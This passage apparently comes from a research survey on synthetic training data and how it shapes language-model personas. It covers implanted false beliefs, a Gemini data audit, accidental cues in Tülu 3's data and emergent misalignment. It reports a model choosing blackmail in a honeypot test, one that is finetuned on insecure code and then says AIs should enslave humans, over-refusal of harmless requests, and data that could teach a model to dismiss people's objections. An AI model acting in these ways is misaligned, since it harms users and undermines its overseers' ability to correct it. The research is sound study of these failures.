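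The model then read definitions of new aliases, with no questions to show which were correct. It later answered questions about these aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. Ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from each source, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

In the experiment, the model learned to discount a tag because the statements that followed it conflicted with other data, so the result does not show that a model would distrust text merely because it is synthetic. In one test, the model even learned definitions with an unfamiliar third tag better than those with the reliable tag. A model would probably learn to discount documents about well-behaved AIs only if they conflicted with the rest of its training data.

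#### Implanted beliefs

The best evidence on how models treat fabricated documents comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They used synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 web pages.

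The model used plausible false claims when writing code or estimating a bakery's costs, and defended them against another model over several turns of debate. Its belief in them weakened only slightly when it was told that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. Claims that contradict basic knowledge were held less firmly. A model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

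Slocum and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements in a smaller model. The probe detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Detecting a falsehood this way does not prove that the model disbelieves it, since the probe may respond to other peculiarities of the documents.

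#### The replies

A commenter on the post objected that there was no empirical evidence for the predicted resentment. The commenter thought a model that starts post-training with a neutral character is more likely to resent that training than a model given a good start by synthetic documents is to resent the documents. The commenter also suggested telling the model openly that the stories are synthetic and what they are for, and the post's author agreed that this would be easy and worth doing.

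The commenter also pointed out that Slocum and colleagues found the apparent credibility of sources made almost no difference to what the model believed, whether they replaced invented experts with real ones or removed them. The author replied that more capable models, with a more exact picture of the world, might come to treat synthetic stories about AI as Llama treats the inverse cube law. Slocum and colleagues report some evidence against this: SDF became more effective as models grew, and it still worked on models that knew about the technique. They caution that much more capable systems may differ.

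The author concedes that the experiments differ enormously in scale, with 11 billion synthetic tokens in alignment pretraining, 20 million in Slocum and colleagues' study of implanted beliefs, and roughly 2 million in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' study. The 11 billion tokens include both good and bad examples, so Tice and colleagues trained each model on only about half of them, which is still about 275 times as many as Slocum and colleagues used. But synthetic documents made up half of Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuning mixture and only about 1% of Tice and colleagues' data, so neither study shows how a model treats a large body of fabricated text spread thinly through pretraining.

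Another commenter questioned the third step. To become distrustful, a model would have to understand its situation while reading the documents, or recall them in detail later. By then it would have read synthetic text written for many purposes and would have no obvious reason to single out the stories about good AIs. The author answered that worked problems that build a skill differ from documents that appear to describe the world. A model might also store the two kinds of text differently in pretraining, and reason about the difference only after post-training has given it a personality.

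The fourth step seems the weakest. A model that recognises every synthetic document could still take them as fiction, instruction or an ordinary part of how developers build models. The rebellious child is one of many characters the model could adopt, and the post gives no evidence that models favour it.

### Varied documents and implausible claims

The evidence on implanted beliefs also suggests how atypical these documents should be. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. This made little difference when they asked about a claim directly, but a large difference when they asked about its indirect consequences, such as safety rules in a commercial bakery. A developer who wants a persona to affect conduct in new situations needs the model to learn such indirect consequences.

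Slocum and colleagues started from poor drafts, which had vague claims, contradictions and unfilled placeholders for names, and had Claude correct one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents agree with one another and state the claim clearly strengthened belief in the claim considerably, while making them more realistic did little. This supports varying the format and setting while keeping the account of the character consistent.

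When Slocum and colleagues cut the number of training documents from 40,000 to 2,000 while keeping the number of training steps the same, the model's belief in the more plausible claims did not weaken, but its belief in one of the most implausible claims fell from 80% to 50%. A larger and more varied set of documents can therefore compensate for some implausibility, but the model may still abandon the belief under scrutiny.

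The three experiments differ in how much a model has to accept as fact from their documents. A news article about an AI that never existed is false if taken literally, so the argument from fabrication applies most strongly to it. A document explaining an assistant's specification becomes accurate once the developer trains the assistant to follow it. The comments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* express values, so they need not make false claims about the world, and an explicit marker before them separates them from the original page.

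A document can show an unusual trait without describing an unlikely event. An AI that is comfortable with being turned off can appear in a plain conversation about scheduled maintenance or in an openly fictional story. Deliberately strange documents may be easier to detect, even when a developer varies them widely. The probe's classifications depended partly on how normal a text seemed, and Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

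## Gemini 3 Flash: repeated patterns in data meant to teach good traits

A dataset that consistently portrays a good character can still teach a model the wrong behavior if nearly every example shows the same trait. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's commercial models, to have a list of good traits, including knowing when to act and when to check with the user first. To teach this trait, the team generated chats in which the user leaves out something important and the assistant asks about it. The trained model then asked for clarification constantly, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Each chat looked reasonable on its own, and the pattern was visible only across the whole dataset.

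The team's pipeline adapts Anthropic's method for writing dilemmas and Li and colleagues' midtraining on documents, and uses a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to generate the text. It also discards prompts whose embeddings are too similar. This filter was unlikely to catch the clarifying questions, because requests to plan a wedding and to fix a database have very different embeddings even if the assistant responds to both with a question.

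SFT improved scores on four quite different tests, even though the training chats were all single exchanges in which a user wants difficult advice. In one test, the model plays a therapist whose client has delusions. Two others test AI agents, one under pressure to meet a target and the other facing a threat to its autonomy. In the last, an auditor model spends five turns trying to make the model violate a trait. Midtraining on documents helped on most of the tests, and general ability changed little. The team published this as an informal update, so much of its advice about data rests on experience rather than controlled comparisons.

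Habits learned from chat examples matter especially for this model. In an earlier post, Google DeepMind attributed most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining and SFT together rather than to RL, but warned that this may not hold for other models.

### Why the model learned to ask every time

According to the team, a model trained on too many examples of the form "if X, then Y" learns "always do Y". X is a situation that calls for a trait, and Y is showing the trait. If every request in a dataset is unclear, "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask" predict the responses equally well, so checking whether a request is clear doesn't improve the model's predictions.

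Suppose instead that a fraction q of the requests are clear and receive a direct answer. A model that ignores the difference can do no better than give a direct answer probability q every time. Its average loss on the choice between asking and answering is then

loss = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

A model that identifies clear requests can bring this loss close to zero. Learning the condition therefore can't reduce the loss if no requests are clear, but it can reduce it by up to 0.06 if 1% are clear and up to 0.50 if 20% are.

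*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) reports a similar shortcut inside models trained on a narrow subject. One model had learned false claims about baking from synthetic documents. Even on unrelated web text, its internal activity differed from the original model's in a direction associated with baking. When the researchers amplified that difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced something closer to a cake recipe.

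They then replaced the trained models' activity along such directions with the original models' activity. This made the models worse at predicting their training documents and, in two of three cases, better at predicting ordinary web text. The models had evidently lowered their loss by representing the shared subject all the time. The experiment was about document subjects rather than traits, but the same kind of overfitting could produce an assistant that always asks for clarification.

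#### Questions that only look ambiguous

A controlled experiment suggests which examples a dataset needs to teach a model when to ask for clarification. In *A Small Model Asks Better*, He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026) trained a small IBM model to decide whether a user's last question needed clarifying. Their training data had 967 ambiguous questions, 1,800 plainly clear ones and 742 that look ambiguous but are clear in context. For example, "When are the services of this division available?" is clear if the user has just mentioned working in the Northeast division. The table shows the model's accuracy with and without this last group in its training data.

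| Test questions | All training data | Without questions that only look ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 84.6% | 97.1% |
| Plainly clear | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Clear, but look ambiguous | 87.3% | 35.4% |

Training on plainly clear questions was enough to stop the model from asking for clarification on everything. But without the harder examples, it still asked for clarification on nearly two-thirds of the questions that looked ambiguous but were clear. Removing those examples also raised the share of ambiguous questions in the training data from 28% to 35%, which may have contributed. With the harder examples included, the model missed more of the questions that really were ambiguous.

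Models are poor at writing such borderline cases on request. He and colleagues asked a large Mistral model for ambiguous questions, but human reviewers found that many of the results were clear in context. If a developer skipped this kind of review and trained an assistant to ask for clarification on every generated question, some of the examples would teach it to ask unnecessary questions.

### An audit in three passes

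After the clarification problem, the DeepMind team built an audit that looks for patterns across a finished dataset:

1. **Scan.** A language model reads several batches of examples and lists recurring features of structure, rhetoric or behaviour in each batch.
2. **Cluster.** The audit merges duplicate features and keeps only those that appeared in more than one scan.
3. **Count.** An LLM judge looks for each remaining feature in a larger sample, using a broad threshold (loosely present) and a strict one (unambiguously present).

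The scan can find patterns that nobody thought to look for, unlike a list of forbidden phrases. It also covers what the assistant does, whereas most of the diversity scores described earlier depend on wording or topic. The count then shows whether a pattern noticed in a few batches is common in the rest of the data.

A high count does not show that a pattern is harmful or too common. A clarifying question in half of the examples would be fine if half of the requests were unclear. To judge this, a developer could run the same count on ordinary chats, or count how often the pattern appears when it is not called for. The audit also looks only for patterns that are present, so it could easily miss what the dataset lacks, such as simple questions.

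The audit also relies on language models at every step, and they may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the data. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) uses a stricter check for claims about behaviour. A separate verifier receives the claim but not the reasoning that led to it and must write test cases that could disprove it.

### Filtering out two habits

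The team used the audit to investigate why a model was doing worse on the delusion test. They found that many training responses opened by validating the user's emotions. At first they blamed this pattern, because an assistant that begins by affirming someone's feelings might go on to accept their account of events.

To test the idea, the team chose two patterns that each appeared in more than 20% of the data: the validating opening and the direct verdict, an opening sentence that directly agrees with or rejects the user's premise. For each pattern, the team removed the examples with it and trained a new model on the rest. Removing direct verdicts reduced their frequency in the model's responses from 52% to 41%, and removing validating openings reduced theirs from 26% to 20%.

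The two models trained on filtered data and the model trained on all the synthetic chats scored about equally well on the test for confirming delusions, and all three did much better than a model trained on no synthetic data. This result counts against the team's first explanation. It also shows that a model can pick up a habit from its data without a visible change in the test score that the habit seemed most likely to affect.

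The experiment doesn't show that validating openings are harmless, because filtering reduced the habit by less than a quarter. Even if every confirmed delusion had resulted from a validating opening, the score might have fallen by only about a quarter, which could be hard to distinguish from chance. Filtering also removed whole examples, probably including many conversations with distressed users, so any benefit from fewer validating openings could have been offset by less training on such conversations. Rewriting the openings while keeping the rest of each response would better isolate their effect.

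#### Why filtering did so little

Earlier experiments by the same team suggest why the habits persisted. For a post on why filters fail, Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, the model often doubted that the year was 2026 and chose blackmail in a honeypot evaluation. It did both much less when trained on the responses already in Olmo 3's data, which other models had written.

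The team then tested two small groups of the 10,000 prompts: 734 where at least one of the two responses mentioned a date, and 540 where at least one involved roleplay. Replacing only Gemini's responses to the date prompts with the alternatives largely removed the confusion about dates, and replacing only its responses to the roleplay prompts largely removed the blackmail. Dropping the same prompts from the data had almost no effect.

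One possible explanation is that milder forms of the behaviour remain in other examples, where a filter doesn't recognise them. Another, based on the selection hypothesis, is that the remaining responses still suggest the same Assistant character, and the model infers the missing behaviour from the rest of that character. The team could not tell which explanation was right. But the results suggest that a developer who wants to remove a habit should supply examples of the preferred behaviour instead of only filtering out examples of the habit.

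#### Other evidence on warmth

Research on warmer models gives a reason to take the original worry seriously. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on 1,617 conversations whose responses they had rewritten in a warmer style. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style did nearly as well as the originals, or better.

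In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation. They built a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and also trained models on the original responses with their tone unchanged. Those models lost about as much reliability as the warm ones. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% with either dataset. Shi and colleagues mainly blame the mismatch between the training conversations and the test tasks, although they found that uniform warmth hurt performance on some tasks more than a tone suited to the subject did.

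The two groups used different models and different neutral comparisons, so their disagreement is unresolved. Both also altered the tone of whole responses, a much larger change than removing some of the validating openings.

### Mixing in ordinary chats

The most direct remedy for an over-represented trait is to add examples that don't involve it. The DeepMind team mixed its synthetic chats with the ordinary SFT data used for the starting checkpoint and reports that this helped a lot. Training a finished model on synthetic chats alone was much more likely to produce strange, collapsed behaviour.

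Part of the benefit comes from covering more of what people ask for. A dataset in which every question tests a trait leaves out many ordinary requests. The team's synthetic chats, for example, contained no tool calls, and models trained on them sometimes became worse at using tools. This can make a model look safer, because a model that can't operate a tool may give a made-up reason for not using it, and a test may score that as a refusal to do something wrong.

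Ordinary data can also weaken the intended lesson. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 synthetic documents about a false claim with varying amounts of web text. Adding only 4,000 web pages clearly reduced the traces of the subject in the models' activations, and adding 80,000 brought the models' steered outputs close to normal. But in a small Llama model, the added text also weakened belief in the false claims.

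The stage of training at which ordinary data is included may also matter. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes a model pretrained on a mixture containing 5% specialised data, which was repeated more than 33 times. When later fine-tuned on the specialised dataset alone, this model still overfitted less than one that had not been trained on it before. The general text in the pretraining mixture had apparently kept the model from memorising the specialised data.

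Training on ordinary chats should stop a model from asking what "1+1" means. It may not help much with borderline cases, since the plainly clear questions in He and colleagues' data did not teach their model to handle clear questions that looked ambiguous. A developer would also need examples of situations that seem to call for a trait but don't. For candour, an example might be a user who shares a eulogy an hour before the funeral and asks only for help with pronunciation. The DeepMind team's most successful traits document explained how to weigh traits against each other and when not to follow them. Earlier versions were short lists, which the team suspects led the generating model to force traits into conversations where they did not fit.

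### Planning the documents and excluding stock plots

Midtraining was harder to get right than SFT. The team spent many weeks without good results, and several attempts severely damaged the model's general abilities. The team suspects that starting from a pretrained checkpoint helped, because a model that had already learned to chat could lose that ability during midtraining.

The team also began planning the "what, how and why" of each document before writing it. The "what" is the trait, and the "how" is what the trait leads Gemini to do in the document. The "why" is the reason the action shows the trait, along with a way to convey that reason to the reader, such as having somebody quote Gemini's explanation or letting the consequences make it clear. A model then criticised each draft for naturalness and for how well it showed the trait, ideally rewriting it from scratch. The team recommends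 spending the most money on this stage if the budget is limited.

The audit found a stock plot in the early documents, in which a character criticises Gemini for some action and then suddenly realises that Gemini was right. The team thinks such stories sent the model a muddled signal. A model could also learn from them that people who object to its actions are usually mistaken, which would be bad for an assistant that should accept correction. The revised instructions exclude this plot and text that reads like corporate praise of the model. The team expects other generating models to have different stock plots, so developers would need to audit their own data instead of copying the list.

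The team did not run comprehensive ablations of these changes to the documents. It chose them by comparing the datasets that worked with those that failed. Those datasets differed in several ways at once, so some of the changes may have had no effect.

Its early failures show that a model can learn a description of a character without adopting it. When asked about important values, the first midtrained models could already name more of the intended traits, but they did not reliably show them in conversation. Recall is easier to measure, but a developer who tests only recall could miss this gap, even though Kutasov and colleagues found that recall of Claude's constitution and good behaviour tended to rise together. The DeepMind team found conversations of several turns more informative. For example, an assistant that abandons its view whenever a user pushes back can look steady in a single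 exchange.

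## Tülu 3: accidental links between separately made datasets

The clarifying questions in Gemini's training chats were a fault in one dataset, so an audit of that dataset could reveal them. A model can also learn a bad habit from a combination of datasets that each look sound. Suppose a developer teaches coding with formally worded prompts and everything else mostly with plain ones. Across the collection, formal wording then predicts code, though nobody intended this. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) name this problem after the separate chunks of data that developers combine for post-training, each designed to teach a particular behaviour.

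They traced such links in Tülu 3, the open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), whose training data is public. To build its SFT data, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (*Tülu 3*, 2024) looked for the mixture of data that gave the best scores for each skill, such as mathematics or safety, then combined these mixtures and adjusted the result. Lambert and colleagues chose data partly for its diversity, and the final collection is very diverse. Its 939,344 prompts come from 19 datasets and include real conversations with chatbots, examples written by experts, questions in many languages, and synthetic problems written using about 250,000 Persona Hub profiles.

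### When a style predicts a behaviour

The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in this data, and about 85% of those occurrences are in one coding dataset, Evol CodeAlpaca, which supplies only 11% of the prompts. Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 sometimes answers with code when a prompt uses elaborate words like this, even if the question is about language.

Someone reading through the coding dataset could easily miss this, because the word occurs only about 1,700 times in 107,276 examples, so fewer than 2% of them contain it. But a model learns to predict the response from the prompt, so how often code follows the word matters more than how often the word appears.

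The usual diversity scores can miss the problem too. Suppose a collection teaches four behaviours and uses four styles of prompt, all equally often. The entropy of the styles is log 4, or 1.39, whether each behaviour has a style of its own or every behaviour appears in every style. The difference shows up in the entropy of the styles within each behaviour:

H(S | B) = −Σ p(b) Σ p(s | b) log p(s | b)

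Here p(b) is the share of examples that teach behaviour b, and p(s | b) is the share of those examples written in style s. The result is 0 if each behaviour has its own style and 1.39 if styles and behaviours are fully mixed. At 0, a model can choose the behaviour from the style alone, without learning the real reason for it.

Researchers have long known that models learn shortcuts, such as recognising an animal from the background of a photograph. In that case, the model's answer can be compared with a clear right answer. Murray and colleagues argue that post-training data is harder to check because it shows that a behaviour should occur but seldom shows where it should stop. For example, a response in which the assistant corrects a false claim doesn't show which features of the prompt called for the correction.

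### Finding failures and tracing them

Murray and colleagues built two tools. SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) searches for ordinary-looking prompts that trigger a failure described in words, such as contradicting a user who is right. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. The search goes as follows:

1. A language model describes the prompts in Tülu 3's SFT data with short attributes, such as "The query is in Russian". These attributes form a pool.
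2. SURF draws up to five attributes from the pool, and a language model writes a prompt that fits all of them. Each round typically produces 360 prompts.
3. The model under test answers the prompts, and an LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 against a rubric. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far. It gives each attribute a weight equal to the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that were written to fit it.
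5. The next round draws attributes in proportion to their weights.

An attribute that belongs to two kept prompts with scores of 90 and 80 has a weight of 170, so SURF draws it about four times as often as an attribute whose only kept prompt scored 40. The scores usually settle after 5 to 15 rounds. Each search concentrates on a few kinds of prompt, so Murray and colleagues typically run 15 searches in parallel to find different kinds.

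TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) then looks for the source of a failure in the training data:

1. In advance, a language model writes ten attributes for every training prompt and ten for every response. A program sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature.
2. One judge describes the failing response without seeing the rubric. A second judge, which has the rubric, picks the three features most responsible for the failure. Murray and colleagues split the task because a single judge with the rubric tended to write empty descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".
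3. For each of these features, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training data. It then counts how often each cluster occurs among the prompts that go with them.
4. A language model writes attributes for the failing prompt. The one whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

When TURF traced the unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 matches had a prompt with highly formal vocabulary. However, TURF does not compare this count with how common such prompts are in the whole collection, so a feature found throughout the collection could rank first without being a cue. Even a real link in the data may not have caused the failure. To test that, researchers have to change the data and retrain the model.

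### Failures in commercial models

Murray and colleagues ran SURF on several commercial models from late 2025 as well as on Tülu 3. Each search returned 75 prompts with the model's answers. The table gives the share of these answers that violated the rubric, for four kinds of failure.

| Model | Unnecessary code | Ignoring distress or other needs | Contradicting a correct user | Refusing a harmless request |
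|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 12% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32% | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 63% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 12% | 88% | 12% | 13% |
| Tülu 3 | 47% | 100% | 85% | 97% |

With typical settings, a set of searches tries between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts and returns only 75 of the worst, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The 100% for GPT-5.1 means that SURF found 75 harmless requests that the model refused. A model with a low figure can still fail. GPT-5.1 scores 0% for unnecessary code, yet one of the published examples shows it turning a list of plans for different kinds of weather into a Python program. Tülu 3's figures may be high partly because the attributes came from its own training data.

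The failures recur across repeated samples and rewordings of the same prompt. Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine sets of searches, reworded each one 20 times, and sampled 100 answers to every version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly.

Some failures depend on small differences in wording. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues then tried 60 versions of a similar question, 20 times each. Haiku always answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". The researchers found no clear rule and could not look for the cause because Anthropic's training data is private.

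Other failures affect how the assistant treats people. Claude Opus 4.5 mistook a worried parent's message about a son locked in his room for a riddle and answered that the boy was a donkey. When Gemini 3 reviewed code whose comments suggested that the author was in distress, it criticised the comments as distracting. An assistant that comforts people in ordinary chats, but not when their distress appears in code comments, has an unstable character that an average score hides. These cues change a model's character only where they appear, though narrow data can also change it everywhere.

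When Murray and colleagues added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, the failures became much rarer but did not disappear. These prompts describe the intended behaviour in detail, but that may not be the only reason they help. In a test on Tülu 3, adding earlier exchanges to the conversation reduced one wrong behaviour even when those exchanges were examples of it. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the cue in short conversations without any context, so anything placed before the question made the cue less recognisable.

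### Other cues in Tülu 3

#### Who made the model

Lambert and colleagues wrote answers by hand to 24 prompts about Tülu 3 itself, including who made it, and repeated each one ten times. Murray and colleagues count 220 such examples among about 940,000. These were enough to teach the model its origin, but its answers sometimes also credit Ai2 with other companies' models, such as Claude. The underlying Llama model has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, nine months after Anthropic announced Claude, so it had probably learned who made Claude.

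A filter may be part of the reason. Lambert and colleagues filtered their other datasets to remove responses that mentioned language models or their developers, presumably so that Tülu 3 would not claim to be ChatGPT. This would also have removed most examples that correctly credit another company. That left the handwritten answers as nearly the only ones about who made a model, and all of them named Ai2.

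#### LaTeX and invented tool output

NuminaMath-TIR, a mathematics dataset, makes up 6.8% of the SFT data. In 65% of its solutions, the assistant writes code that uses sympy, a Python algebra library. Tülu 3 cannot run such code, so it sometimes invents the output.

The dataset also differs from the others in its formatting. LaTeX, a markup language for formulas, appears in 23% of its prompts but only 0.07% of prompts in the other mathematics datasets. By Lambert and colleagues' counts, that is about 14,800 prompts versus about 190. Nearly all the mathematics prompts with LaTeX therefore come from the one dataset that trains the model to call sympy.

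To test the link, Murray and colleagues took problems from another mathematics collection and added LaTeX markup, such as dollar signs around the numbers, without changing the problems themselves. Tülu 3 used sympy 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because the invented output was often wrong. The effect persisted after RL that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. This may be because the model sometimes guesses the output correctly, and RL then rewards the invented call along with the answer.

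#### A format that shortens answers

Tülu 3's data also includes tasks in which the model extracts information from a passage. Their prompts have headings such as "Context:" and ask for a brief answer such as yes or no. Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logical reasoning questions from the BIG-Bench benchmark into this format but did not ask for brief answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often only a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The length and accuracy of responses from Qwen2-7B, another developer's model, changed little, which suggests that the new format did not make the questions harder in general.

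A benchmark score can therefore depend on whether the questions happen to resemble one of the training datasets, so a heading alone could make two models that reason equally well score differently.

#### Smaller habits and plain mistakes

Some cues change only how Tülu 3 responds. When asked in English how many planets the solar system has, it gives the number and lists the planets, but in Malay it gives only the number. The phrase "Write a Python function" makes it leave out the usual introductory sentence.

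If a mathematics problem gives a character a backstory, Tülu 3 is more likely to use one particular solution format. Lambert and colleagues used Persona Hub profiles to write many of the mathematics problems, which would produce such backstories. The profiles were meant to add variety by changing the people in the problems, but they may also have given these problems a recognisable style that became a cue for the format.

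Murray and colleagues also found examples that were simply bad. One training prompt asks how to get a child excited about reading, and the response is a short story about a boy called Alex. In tests, the trained model gave literary responses to simple questions like this one about 8% of the time. The data also contains several refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and Tülu 3 learned to refuse harmless questions about that phone.

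### Changing the data to test the cause

The most thorough causal test concerns false claims about inventions. Tülu 3's data includes CoCoNot, a set of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back when a request is mistaken or inappropriate. About 250 of them falsely credit someone with an invention, for example by asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response explains that he didn't. The trained model also rejects true claims when a question assumes them in the same way. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it.

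Every example in this group is correct, but all of the questions in this form have a false premise, so training on them doesn't reward the model for checking the history. Gemini's clarifying questions had the same problem, and mixing in ordinary chats helped a lot there. But CoCoNot was already mixed with 928,000 other examples, many of them direct answers to factual questions, and the model still learned the wrong rule. Apparently, ordinary examples don't correct what a model learns from a cue unless they contain that cue too.

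Murray and colleagues trained a series of models and varied the data in three ways:

- They changed the number of rebuttals of false invention claims. With fewer of them, the models rejected fewer true claims.
- They added questions in the same form about real inventions, with correct answers. This also reduced the error, even when the rebuttals stayed in the data.
- They removed the rest of CoCoNot. The models then contradicted true claims less often in general, with the same number of invention rebuttals.

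The models went on rejecting more than 90% of false claims in all cases, so reducing the error did not make them gullible.

If 250 true claims were added to the 250 false ones, for example, only half of the questions in this form would be answered with a rejection, so checking the claim would improve the model's predictions.

The result for the rest of CoCoNot shows that the error has a second source. Those prompts don't use the invention format, but they seem to make the model generally more willing to contradict people. This would fit the selection hypothesis, since 11,000 examples of an assistant pushing back are evidence for a more argumentative character. The effect of 250 examples therefore depends on what the model learns from the other datasets, so a developer who tests each dataset separately would miss it.

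A second experiment examined a harmless phrase, "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 of Tülu 3's training examples are mathematics problems in two numbered parts, and 93% of the responses to prompts with that structure contain the phrase. Tülu 3 repeats it when given such a problem. Models trained without the phrase never used it, so it did not come from pretraining. When Murray and colleagues mixed examples with and without the phrase, the models' use of it varied with the mixture.

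#### Later training and larger models

These experiments used only SFT, so they do not show what a full training sequence would do. Murray and colleagues give some indirect evidence by comparing the released versions of Tülu 3 after SFT, after preference tuning and after RL. The cues became stronger at some stages and weaker at others, but they generally did not disappear. The researchers found no rule that predicted the changes. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes an extreme case in a deliberately simple setting. The same questions appeared under two formatting tags, and RL on questions with one tag reduced performance to zero on questions with the other.

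Using a larger model does not solve the problem either. The versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters share the same SFT data, and all three had clearly learned the cues, although the smallest followed them most consistently.

### Balancing styles within each behaviour

Benchmark averages would not have revealed most of these links. Lambert and colleagues tested their mixture by removing one group of data at a time. When they removed the safety data, the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same. They concluded that safety was largely independent of the rest. Their safety category includes CoCoNot, but none of their benchmarks asked when a real inventor had invented something.

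Reading the data may not reveal the links either. For *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues built thousands of small, ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour on subjects the data doesn't cover. Machine learning researchers correctly predicted a dataset's effect in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model scored 86% on the same 64 datasets, so automated review could help. Ye and colleagues searched for effects that were hard to foresee, so accidental links may be easier to notice. But they also mention a real case in which a dataset of business skills, used by Anthropic to train Claude Opus 4.7, turned out to make the model more dishonest.

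A developer can look for imbalances directly by labelling every example in the combined collection with its behaviour and its style. The developer can then check whether each behaviour appears in several styles, and also needs to check whether each style appears with several behaviours. The first check could miss the problem in the "elucidate" case, because most of the coding prompts don't contain the word. The gap was in the other datasets, which had too few formal prompts with ordinary answers.

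Some links are real and worth keeping. A model should expect a prompt full of LaTeX to be about mathematics, since it usually is, but it shouldn't take the markup as a sign that it can run sympy. Deciding which links are accidental takes judgement, and the number of combinations grows quickly, with 20 behaviours and 50 styles already giving 1,000 pairs. Unneeded refusals seem a sensible place to start, since refusing conflicts directly with being helpful and SURF's searches found more violations of that kind, on average, than of any other.

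To fill the gaps, a developer can write new examples or restyle existing ones. Restyling needs care, because about a quarter of the rewrites in PersonaFactory changed the request, so the old responses no longer matched it. New examples also have to include cases where the behaviour would be wrong. Lambert and colleagues did this for refusals and found that contrasting prompts, such as those in CoCoNot, kept the model from refusing safe requests too often. The questions about inventions had no such contrast. To teach an assistant to admit its mistakes, a developer would need examples in several formats, and each format would also need exchanges in which the assistant was right and kept to its answer.

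## Narrow unusual data that changes the whole persona

Unlike the cues in Tülu 3's data, some narrow training data changes a model's behaviour even on subjects that no example mentions. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a harmful case, which they call emergent misalignment, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

### Harmful answers from insecure code

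Their training set had 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. Every response was code with a security flaw and no comment, and no request mentioned security. After SFT on this data, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, for example, it wrote that AIs should rule the world and enslave humans.

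Betley and colleagues measured the effect with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and coherent answers below 30 counted as misaligned. The trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Betley and colleagues caution that these tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice.

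Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of control model. One learned from secure code, another learned to comply with harmful requests, and the third learned from the same insecure code, but in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach people about security. None of the three became broadly misaligned in the same way. Since the third model learned from the same code, the code's flaws alone can't explain the misalignment. The researchers suggest that the difference comes from the intent implied by the examples.

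The effect is broad, but it is stronger when the test questions resemble the training data. Misaligned answers became more common when the questions asked for Python strings or JSON, which look more like the training data. In another experiment, models were trained on nearly 15,000 lists of numbers from a copy of GPT-4o that had instructions to be evil. The lists often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. These models gave the most misaligned answers when the test questions had the same structure as the training prompts.

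The effect does not require safety training either, since the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B also became misaligned after training on insecure code. The model answered every question with code, so Betley and colleagues put their questions inside a programming task. This makes its high rates of misalignment hard to compare with those of chat models.

### How well a trait is learned and how far it spreads

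A developer might hope to teach a narrow behaviour thoroughly while keeping it narrow. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that this is difficult. They trained five open models on unsafe advice or on flattery in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the trait appeared there and in other domains. For each pair of domains, the two rates approximately followed

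Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

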